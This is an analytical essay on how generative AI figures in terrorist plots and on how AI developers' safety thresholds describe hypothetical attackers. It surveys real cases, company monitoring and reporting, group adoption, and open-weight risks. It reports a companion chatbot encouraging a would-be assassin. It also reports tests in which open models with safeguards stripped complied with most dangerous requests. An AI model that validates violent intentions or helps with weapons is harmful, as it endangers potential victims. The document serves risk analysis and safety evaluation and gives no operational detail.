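The first attacker chooses a bomb either way. AI's help with bombs makes a switch slightly less likely, because a biological attack would now need a 20 percent chance of success to be the better choice, up from 17 percent. The second attacker switches because a biological attack needs only a 2 percent chance of success to be the better choice. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why easier weapons offer little protection against someone who wants to kill more people than bombs can.

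*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (CSIS, 2026), a brief from an American think tank, reaches a similar conclusion without a model. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the last decade, and CSIS expects most groups to keep using them because they are cheap and reliable. CSIS is more concerned about cults and what the FBI calls nihilistic violent extremists, people who hate society at large and want it to collapse. Many of them seek mass casualties and have no constituents to worry about.

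By making bombs easier to build, AI could also change how biological plots end. Some of the plotters in Binder's count had already given up on unconventional weapons and turned to conventional ones. With AI's help, more of the people who give up on biological or chemical weapons may go on to kill with conventional ones. That would lower the risk of an epidemic but increase the number of conventional attacks.

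### Long conversations

On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, in the grounds of Windsor Castle, where he had come with a loaded crossbow to kill Queen Elizabeth II. In the weeks before, he exchanged thousands of messages with Sarai, a companion chatbot that he treated as his girlfriend. He also thought of Sarai as an angel whom he would rejoin after death, according to GNET (2025), a research network on extremism and technology.

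The chatbot encouraged Chail, but it did not give him the idea. He had already applied for military and police jobs in the hope of getting close to the royal family. He was also mentally ill, so his case is a poor guide to how chatbots affect most users. It does suggest that a conversation can strengthen a person's intention without making them more capable.

CSIS thinks extremist chatbots could do some of a recruiter's or mentor's work by validating grievances, easing doubts and keeping a person engaged for a long time. It also warns against simple causal claims, since most isolated people never become terrorists. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (ISD, 2026), a report on chatbots and AI companions, recommends safety tests with longer, escalating conversations. Single-request tests would miss a change that builds up over weeks.

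A chatbot could also talk someone out of a belief. In 2024 the psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* that short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a chosen conspiracy theory by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. But the participants were ordinary volunteers, and the researchers had instructed the model to argue with them. A companion app designed to please its user may instead strengthen the user's beliefs. *Tell me how to make a bomb* (ICCT, 2026), a survey by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, cites research suggesting that chatbot design tends to reinforce radicalisation rather than reduce it.

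Resolve probably matters more for a biological project than for a stabbing, because the work takes far longer. A chatbot's encouragement might keep a lone actor going, but a good conversation with it might also prompt second thoughts. Nobody seems to have tested either effect on people with violent intentions.

### Plots and attacks involving AI

In an October 2026 survey, ICCT identified at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. One of the most recent was in Montreal, where police arrested a teenager in late August on suspicion of planning a school attack and alleged that AI may have played a part. ICCT judges that AI is "quickly becoming a key feature in terrorist activities".

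Other researchers count more cases because they look more widely. Tech Against Terrorism found 30, which killed more than 70 people in total, according to The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026). The perpetrators had some connection with AI, but this does not show that AI caused the deaths.

The first well-known American case was on 1 January 2025. Matthew Livelsberger, a serving Special Forces soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas as the vehicle exploded, and seven other people suffered minor injuries. Police said he had used ChatGPT while planning. He had years of military training, so the chatbot may have added very little. In writings he left behind, he described the explosion as a wake-up call and denied that it was terrorism.

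The deadliest case was probably the car bomb that killed at least a dozen people near the Red Fort in Delhi in November 2025. Tech Against Terrorism attributes it to an al-Qaeda-aligned cell and says one member had consulted ChatGPT and YouTube. CSIS cites a charge sheet from India's National Investigation Agency that reportedly makes a similar allegation. Both accounts also mention YouTube, which makes it harder to know what the chatbot contributed.

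GNET's list of attackers who discussed their plans with AI also includes a foiled plot in Singapore, an attempted knife attack on Israeli police officers, a mass stabbing at a school and the Palm Springs bombing. Small Wars Journal describes a database of 2025 cases in which plotters used AI to learn, visualize the attack and refine their tactics. The weapons in these accounts are overwhelmingly conventional. The main exception among the jihadist cases is the alleged ricin plot in Gujarat, where the evidence of chatbot use comes from a private company.

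The number of such cases rose significantly during 2025, according to Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026). But chatbot use also grew among people in general. If the share of adults who use a chatbot rises from a tenth to a third, the share of plotters who use one should roughly triple, even if nobody new takes up violence. To show that AI creates intentions, researchers would need to find that total plots had risen, or that particular people had formed a plan only after a chatbot made it look possible, and none of these accounts describes such a person.

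### Reports from AI companies

In July 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that hundreds of ChatGPT users had sought help with biological weapons or poisons. Pearl (2026) writes in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* that these were evidently real users, not hired testers. OpenAI told the *Journal* that most of the requests concerned poisons. Kim Hee-won (2026) writes in the South Korean newspaper *Segye Ilbo* that one user's stated reason was that they wanted to kill their parents.

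OpenAI said in October 2025 that about 800 million people used ChatGPT each week. If "hundreds" means 500, that is fewer than one user in a million. This share does not measure how many people would seriously attempt an attack, because some of the users must have been curious, writing fiction or testing the safeguards, and others with worse intentions may have gone undetected. The preference for poisons fits the criminal motives that dominate START's records of individual perpetrators.

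OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not tell the authorities, and the law did not require it to, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. The Greek news site Newsit reports that the company says it informs the authorities only when it finds an imminent and credible danger to other people. Three police cases from 2026 show what kind of person may be noticed through conversations with a chatbot.

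OpenAI reported a man in Florida to the FBI after he repeatedly threatened to kill his former girlfriend, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Flags Former Goldman Sachs Analyst's ChatGPT Murder Threats* (2026). He spoke of shooting her, although his lawyer later said he owned no guns. Park Ji-eun (2026) reports for the South Korean site inews24 that he pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation.

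Barić (2026) writes in the Croatian newspaper *Jutarnji list* that police in Brazil arrested a 36-year-old farmer after an alert from ChatGPT's safety system reached the FBI. He is accused of planning to kill his eight-year-old son. Uçar (2026), a journalist at the Turkish site Ensonhaber, reports that he had allegedly told ChatGPT about his plans for the murder and for an attack over two months. A possible link to ricin remains unconfirmed.

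The Sydney case is less clear. In October, Australian police charged a 29-year-old man who had allegedly told Claude that he would shoot children at a childcare centre. According to *Man arrested after allegedly discussing Sydney childcare mass shooting plans* (Singh, 2026), police said Interpol had flagged the conversation, but it is unclear whether Anthropic reported it first. The man's lawyer called the messages a stress-induced outburst that followed an attempt to get help with an ear infection. If the lawyer is right, the threat arose during the conversation, but the man had no real intention of carrying it out.

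### How organisations adopt AI

CSIS gives several reasons to expect violent organisations to adopt new technology slowly. A failed experiment wastes money and embarrasses the group. Extensive testing also gives intelligence services more chances to watch or infiltrate the group, so groups that fear detection tend to prefer weapons they already know. CSIS therefore expects groups to adopt commercial AI opportunistically and the effects to accumulate.

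Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge University, found faster adoption of AI in Nigeria than this caution might suggest. She held 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram's two main factions, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. They described dedicated AI units, paid subscriptions and visits from foreign jihadists who trained commanders. One session reportedly brought together 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. Juelich says this organised use began in 2023.

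The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. The terrorism analysts Broekaert and Clarke summarise Cronin's theory that violent extremists typically adopt technologies that are cheap, simple, easy to conceal and available off the shelf. A chatbot meets all of those conditions and a biological weapon meets almost none, so a group could be quick to adopt chatbots and still avoid biological weapons. Boko Haram also operates in remote areas where it has less to fear from the police than a cell in a European city does.

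AI may, however, weaken one reason for caution. "Trial and error can kill you," a former commander told Juelich, in an extract of her article published by Homeland Security News Wire. If advice from a model replaces some dangerous or conspicuous experiments, an organisation may become more willing to try something new, although it would still have to do the remaining work by hand.

Boko Haram's leaders controlled access to AI. Lower-ranking fighters generally could not use it themselves and had to pass questions up to commanders or the AI units. In an organisation run this way, AI does little to help members act against their leaders' wishes, so any restraint the leaders feel would still limit what members do.

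Some of the former members were open to mass-casualty weapons, but the group's use of AI has remained conventional. The interviews don't show that AI produced this openness, which could easily predate the group's use of AI. The evidence comes from people who have left the group and may exaggerate or misremember. Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, and she does not claim that it enabled any attack that would otherwise have been impossible.

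### Who stays out of sight

The table sorts the main cases by actor and weapon, and shows how each instance of AI use became public.

| Case | Actor | Weapon | How the AI use came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windsor, 2021 | Lone actor | Crossbow | Arrest at the scene |
| Las Vegas, 2025 | Lone actor, a serving soldier | Vehicle explosion | Investigation after his death |
| Palm Springs, 2025 | Lone actor with an alleged supplier | Bomb | Investigation after his death |
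| Delhi, 2025 | Jihadist cell | Car bomb | Investigation after the attack |
| Gujarat, 2025 | Alleged jihadist followers with handlers abroad | Toxin | Private company's assessment |
| ChatGPT users, 2025–26 | Mostly unknown; at least one private grievance | Mostly poisons | Company monitoring, then the press |
| Florida, 2026 | Individual with a private grievance | Gun | Company's report to the FBI |
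| Brazil, 2026 | Individual targeting his own son | Unconfirmed | Company's report to the FBI |
| Sydney, 2026 | Individual; motive disputed | Gun | Interpol alert |
| Montreal, 2026 | Teenager with an alleged extremist ideology | Not public | Police statement |
| Northern Yemen, 2026 | Organised cell | Rockets and missiles | Company monitoring |
| Boko Haram, since 2023 | Jihadist organisation | Conventional weapons | Interviews with former members |

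Individuals fill most of the rows, but that is weak evidence of who uses AI most. A company can only see conversations on its own service, and it notices people who state their intentions plainly. Suppose 100 violent people use AI, 80 acting alone and 20 in disciplined groups. If monitoring catches one in five of the individuals and one in 50 of the group members, it will find, on average, 16 individuals and fewer than one group member. Individuals would then make up about 98 percent of known cases but only 80 percent of all cases.

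OpenAI's rule for reporting users further limits what can be learned from police cases. Someone who spends a year studying biology without mentioning a target may not look like an imminent danger, whereas someone who names a victim and a date does. Police cases would therefore contain few biological plots even if such plots were fairly common.

This monitoring does not cover models that people run on their own computers. The model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted 368,944 text-generation models on 26 May 2026, by CSIS's count. Many of these must be small or near-copies of one another, but anyone can download them, and nobody can recall them once people have copies. Tech Against Terrorism tested two open models with their safeguards removed, and they complied with 89 and 100 percent of dangerous requests. A model that complies can still give wrong advice, so a weaker local model may mislead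 its user.

The absence of a known AI-assisted epidemic plot is therefore stronger evidence about careless individuals using commercial services than about organisations or careful people working offline. Future case counts will also need to be interpreted with caution. Members of Congress have proposed bills that would make AI companies report users who seek information about weapons of mass destruction, according to Newsit. If one passes, recorded cases will probably rise sharply, and much of the increase will be people whose accounts companies would previously have closed without telling anyone.

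## How developers and evaluators describe attackers

AI developers have to choose safeguards before they know who will use a model, so their safety policies describe a hypothetical attacker. Nearly all of these descriptions cover what the attacker knows and can afford but leave out what the attacker wants and whose support the attacker needs. Those two factors explain much of the difference between the Tamil Tigers and Aum Shinrikyo.

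### The attackers in company policies

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a model's developer commits to adding safeguards. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. Anthropic's example of such a background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering.

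CB-2 covers new weapons that could be at least as harmful as COVID-19. A model reaches this threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" the project would otherwise need, meaning the expertise of one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The imagined attacker is a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and help from recent PhD graduates of leading universities.

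Anthropic rewrote its CB-2 threshold in May 2026, saying the revision would make it follow the danger more closely (Anthropic, 2026). ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that the earlier wording was about assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" and that Anthropic regards the change as a clarification. But the new wording is about replacing a world-leading specialist, which sounds harder than assisting a team that already has experts, so it may set a higher bar.

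OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also has two levels. A model reaches the High level if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. "Novice" here means anyone with a basic relevant technical background. A model reaches the Critical level if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could do all the engineering for a biological threat without human help once connected to equipment.

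In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) compared the safety policies of twelve developers as of April 2026. Google DeepMind's policy, from September 2025, refers to "low to medium resourced actors". Amazon's refers to "a non-subject matter expert", and Meta's distinguishes small cells with low or moderate skill from well-resourced groups of highly skilled people. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia do not describe an attacker. Zhang objects that many policies never define words such as "expert" and "well-resourced", so two companies may appear to measure the same risk while having different attackers in mind.

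The policies that describe an attacker all do so by skill, resources or both. OpenAI's comes closest to describing motive, with the word "terrorists", but that word would cover both the Tamil Tigers and Aum Shinrikyo, which had different motives.

### Decisions in 2026

Developers increasingly add safeguards because they cannot rule out a danger, without waiting for proof. OpenAI did this in 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which it rated High in biology and chemistry while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In 2026 OpenAI also treated its three GPT-5.6 models as High. Its first Critical rating, announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September, was for cybersecurity.

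On 30 October OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that it is the same model as GPT-6 Astra, with no additional training, but refuses fewer questions. On a test of hazardous biological knowledge, it refused 9.4 percent of questions, compared with 29.2 percent for Astra. OpenAI also counted every refusal as a correct answer, to estimate the ability that safety training might hide. This gave Rosalind-6 a score of 85 percent, above OpenAI's 80 percent guideline for a High rating. OpenAI rated the model High, but not Critical, in biology and chemistry.

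Only approved organisations can use Rosalind-6. Infobae reports that they must show a legitimate mission in the life sciences and a credible use for the model, and limit access to authorised users. OpenAI therefore considers purpose when it decides who gets access, although its thresholds do not. An organisation's mission is much easier to check than a stranger's intentions, but an approved laboratory could still employ someone like Bruce Ivins.

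Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic also could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. The company warned that ruling out the next threshold might soon be difficult or impossible. *CB Threat Models*, an online summary of Anthropic's policy, reports that Claude Mythos Preview probably crossed CB-1 in April. By June the company was offering a general-use model that blocks high-risk biology.

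Once a developer's models have passed the threshold for helping novices, that threshold is of little use for telling them apart. Attention then moves to the CB-2 and Critical thresholds, which concern experts and, in Anthropic's case, well-funded teams. Motive then matters more, because many of the best-funded violent groups also have supporters they could lose by carrying out such an attack.

OpenAI's wording may soon change again. In May, OpenAI (2026) described its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August, the company was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The reported reasons concerned cybersecurity, so the rewrite may not affect how OpenAI describes biological attackers.

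### Too much attention to one scenario

In February 2026, critics argued that safety testing focuses too much on a lone terrorist with a pandemic virus and neglects states and organised groups. They said that tests about viruses are a poor guide to chemical weapons, explosives or non-contagious biological agents, because the technical work is different. They also warned that someone exploring a chemical attack today may be rehearsing for a biological one. They wanted separate tests for each class of weapon, and they wanted governments and companies to combine classified intelligence about violent groups with company data about suspicious users.

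OpenAI's policy supports part of this criticism. The company says it will build safeguards against both chemical and biological threats, but it prioritizes biological tests and uses the results as indicators for chemistry too. Its reason is that a biological attack could be worse. That justifies testing biology first, but it doesn't make a biology test a good measure of help with chemistry. More than three quarters of the events in Binder's count involved chemicals, so a model that is weak in virology but good at chemistry could help more of the people who have tried such attacks than a model with the opposite strengths.

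The thresholds also concern much larger attacks than most on record. OpenAI defines severe harm as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Attacks in START's database have killed about two people on average. OpenAI says its safeguards also address smaller harms, but a model could make small poisonings easier without reaching a threshold.

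The complaint about lone attackers is less convincing. CB-2 is explicitly about a team, and Anthropic has run trials with biologists who have doctorates. OpenAI's November tests also include research skills that would matter more to experts than to novices. In one test that Turner describes, the model estimates which hypotheses an experiment will support, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. But these trials and tests involve only individuals or the model alone. No published trial comes close to reproducing an organisation's ability to divide the work among several people and continue for months.

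### Classifying attackers by resources

Researchers describe attackers more systematically than the companies do. In 2024, Rose and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, divided attackers into five levels, from an individual without expertise to a highly capable group. Righetti uses the same levels. According to Zhang, the scheme separates individuals from groups and grades them by their ability in biological research and in building or adapting AI models.

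Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, divides a risk into three parts: the environment in which people use the model, the source of the threat, and the capability that makes the harm possible. A scale of attackers omits the environment, but the same person using the same model poses a greater risk on a private computer than in a service whose staff monitor conversations.

Zhang's own scheme gives the most detail. It has six attributes, each with four or five levels:

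- Technical sophistication means skill with AI, from typing questions into a chatbot to changing a model's inner workings and making new advances.
- Domain knowledge runs from none to mastery of the relevant science.
- Organisation runs from a person or small cluster working alone to an institution with a hundred or more members.
- Infrastructure runs from publicly available resources to large, permanent facilities.
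- Money runs from less than $1,000 to more than $10 million.
- Time runs from less than a day to more than six months.

Together these levels allow 12,500 profiles. Most will never matter, but the separate attributes distinguish attackers whom a label such as "moderately capable" would group together. One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised graduate researcher who works alone in a shared university laboratory, with very little money but several months to spend. This person already has much of the relevant knowledge, so Zhang suggests testing whether a model helps with planning, and using trained biologists as test participants instead of second-year students. The example also shows that it is easy to misgrade an attribute, because Zhang assigns the researcher the second level of technical sophistication, which is for people who run their own models, even though the researcher has hardly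 used AI beyond ordinary consumer products.

The evidence behind the levels helps in judging existing tests. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000, whereas Aum Shinrikyo's sarin programme cost about $69 million in 2026 prices. Zhang also cites 272 American terrorism cases with usable information on timing. About half took more than 95 days to plan, and a quarter took more than 285, while Hong's laboratory trial lasted eight weeks (56 days). Most of the American plots were presumably conventional, and a biological project would probably take longer.

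### A sect and a separatist movement

Two hypothetical groups, an apocalyptic sect and a separatist movement, each have 80 members under central command, $2 million, their own premises, a few members with biology degrees, and several years available. The table applies Zhang's attributes to both groups, then adds three differences that those attributes don't cover.

| Feature | Apocalyptic sect | Separatist movement |
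|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Basic | Basic |
| Domain knowledge | Some specific expertise | Some specific expertise |
| Organisation | Central command, 30 to 100 members | Central command, 30 to 100 members |
| Infrastructure | Controls its own | Controls its own |
| Money | $1 million to $10 million | $1 million to $10 million |
| Time | More than six months | More than six months |
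| *Support it needs after an attack* | None, since it expects the world to end | Neighbours, donors and foreign sympathisers |
| *People it refuses to harm* | Its own members | Its own people, who live among the enemy |
| *Contagious agent* | Might accept one | Would almost certainly reject one |

The two groups have the same profile under Zhang's scheme. They would also be at the same level of the five-level scale, since they have the same abilities. Shanghai AI Lab's scheme includes the source of the threat, but "malicious group" would describe both. Anthropic's CB-2 would cover either both, as well-resourced teams, or neither.

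In the earlier model of a group's decision, Zhang's attributes help estimate the chance of success and the resources an attempt would take. They don't help estimate what the group would gain, how likely it is to be blamed or how much support it would lose, which determine whether better odds would lead a group to try.

This can distort an estimate of risk. Suppose a region contains nine such movements and one such sect. An evaluator who counts only resources would find ten groups capable of attempting an epidemic, although only the sect would consider it. An evaluator who then excluded the movements could undercount possible chemical attackers, because a movement that would never release a disease might still use gas against an army camp.

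### Whether to add motive

Zhang excluded identity and affiliation because the scheme is meant to describe capacities, but motive still affects some entries. Another of Zhang's examples, a criminal group planning cyberattacks, has a short time horizon because its members want quick profits. A group with the same skills that wanted revenge might work for years.

OpenAI's High threshold also depends indirectly on motive. The company describes the danger as a significant increase in the likelihood and frequency of biological or chemical terrorism. The size of that increase depends on how many novices want to carry out an attack, as well as on how much the model helps them. Zhang argues that evaluators should state their assumptions about attackers so that others can compare results, and the same argument applies to assumptions about how many people want to attack.

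Including motive would also help evaluators match attackers to weapons. A test based on the sect might involve a contagious agent and last for months, while one based on the movement might involve small chemical attacks. Safeguards could differ too, because better methods of tracing an attack could deter the movement but would do little to deter a sect that expects the world to end.

The practical objection to describing attackers by motive is that motives are hard to observe, while skills and money are easier to specify and check. Scholars still disagree about what Aum wanted, decades after its leaders went on trial, and nobody outside al-Qaeda knows why al-Zawahiri called off the New York plot. Evaluators can recruit biology graduates to represent trained attackers, but not people willing to commit mass murder.

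Attackers' motives also change. Aum went from teaching that it could prevent a catastrophe to attempting mass poisonings within about six years, and a separatist movement can produce a splinter faction with different supporters. A description of attackers written for one AI model may be wrong by the time the next model is released.

Profiling is a more serious concern. If safety policies listed religions or political causes, companies might treat their ordinary followers as suspects. A filter that became stricter whenever a user mentioned Islam or the end of the world would obstruct a great many harmless people. It would also miss poisoners with private grudges, who are much more typical of the individuals in START's records.

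Motive is also of limited use in setting a threshold. One willing group may be enough to cause a catastrophe, and a company selling a chatbot to the public cannot give sects and separatists different versions. If a model would substantially help any plausible attacker start an epidemic, the developer needs safeguards, no matter how many other groups would refuse to start one. Information about motive is more useful for choosing tests and estimating how often attacks might occur.

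Evaluators could get most of that benefit without ideological labels by asking whose support an imagined group would need after an attack, whom it would refuse to harm, and whether its leaders could stop a disobedient member. The answers distinguish the sect from the movement without mentioning religion or nationality. Because they describe an imagined attacker, nobody has to judge the beliefs of actual users. Zhang's scheme allows additional attributes and ranges for uncertain values. Where the range is wide, the cautious choice is to test for the least restrained group in it.

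### Open model weights

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it behaves. A developer that publishes them for download can no longer monitor how the model is used or recall it. Anthropic could ban the Yemeni missile developers when it discovered what they were doing, but a company that had published its model's weights could not have banned them and probably would never have known.

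Open models are fairly close in ability to closed ones. Zhang cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. Before releasing an open model in August 2025, OpenAI found that it scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. OpenAI's report concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities. Other companies' open models did about as well, which lets each developer argue that its release adds little. But the total risk can still grow even if each new model is only slightly better than those already available.

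A mistaken assumption about attackers is also harder to correct once a model's weights are published. Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a 5 percent chance that a capable group with nothing to restrain it will appear. If a developer can withdraw its model after a year, the chance that such a group appears while the model is available is 5 percent. If the weights circulate for ten years, the chance is about 40 percent. A developer that publishes weights therefore has to consider groups that do not yet exist and movements that may become more violent, so separatists' restraint today is a weak reason to publish a dangerous model.

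Open weights also make an attacker's own skill with AI less important. In Zhang's scheme, only people at the fourth level or above can alter a model's weights directly, but one skilled person can remove a model's safeguards and share the modified model with people at the lowest level. A scheme that grades each attacker separately doesn't account for help from strangers, who don't have to share the attacker's motives or know that the attacker exists.

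These problems do not rule out every open release. Published weights let outside researchers study models and stop a few companies from controlling the technology, and most models are probably not capable enough to help much with a biological attack. But David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told a Canadian parliamentary committee in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Zhang also found that major open-weight developers such as MiniMax and DeepSeek have largely not published descriptions of the attackers they worry about. Without these, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer considered only a novice with a chatbot or also a wealthy sect running an altered copy on its own computers.
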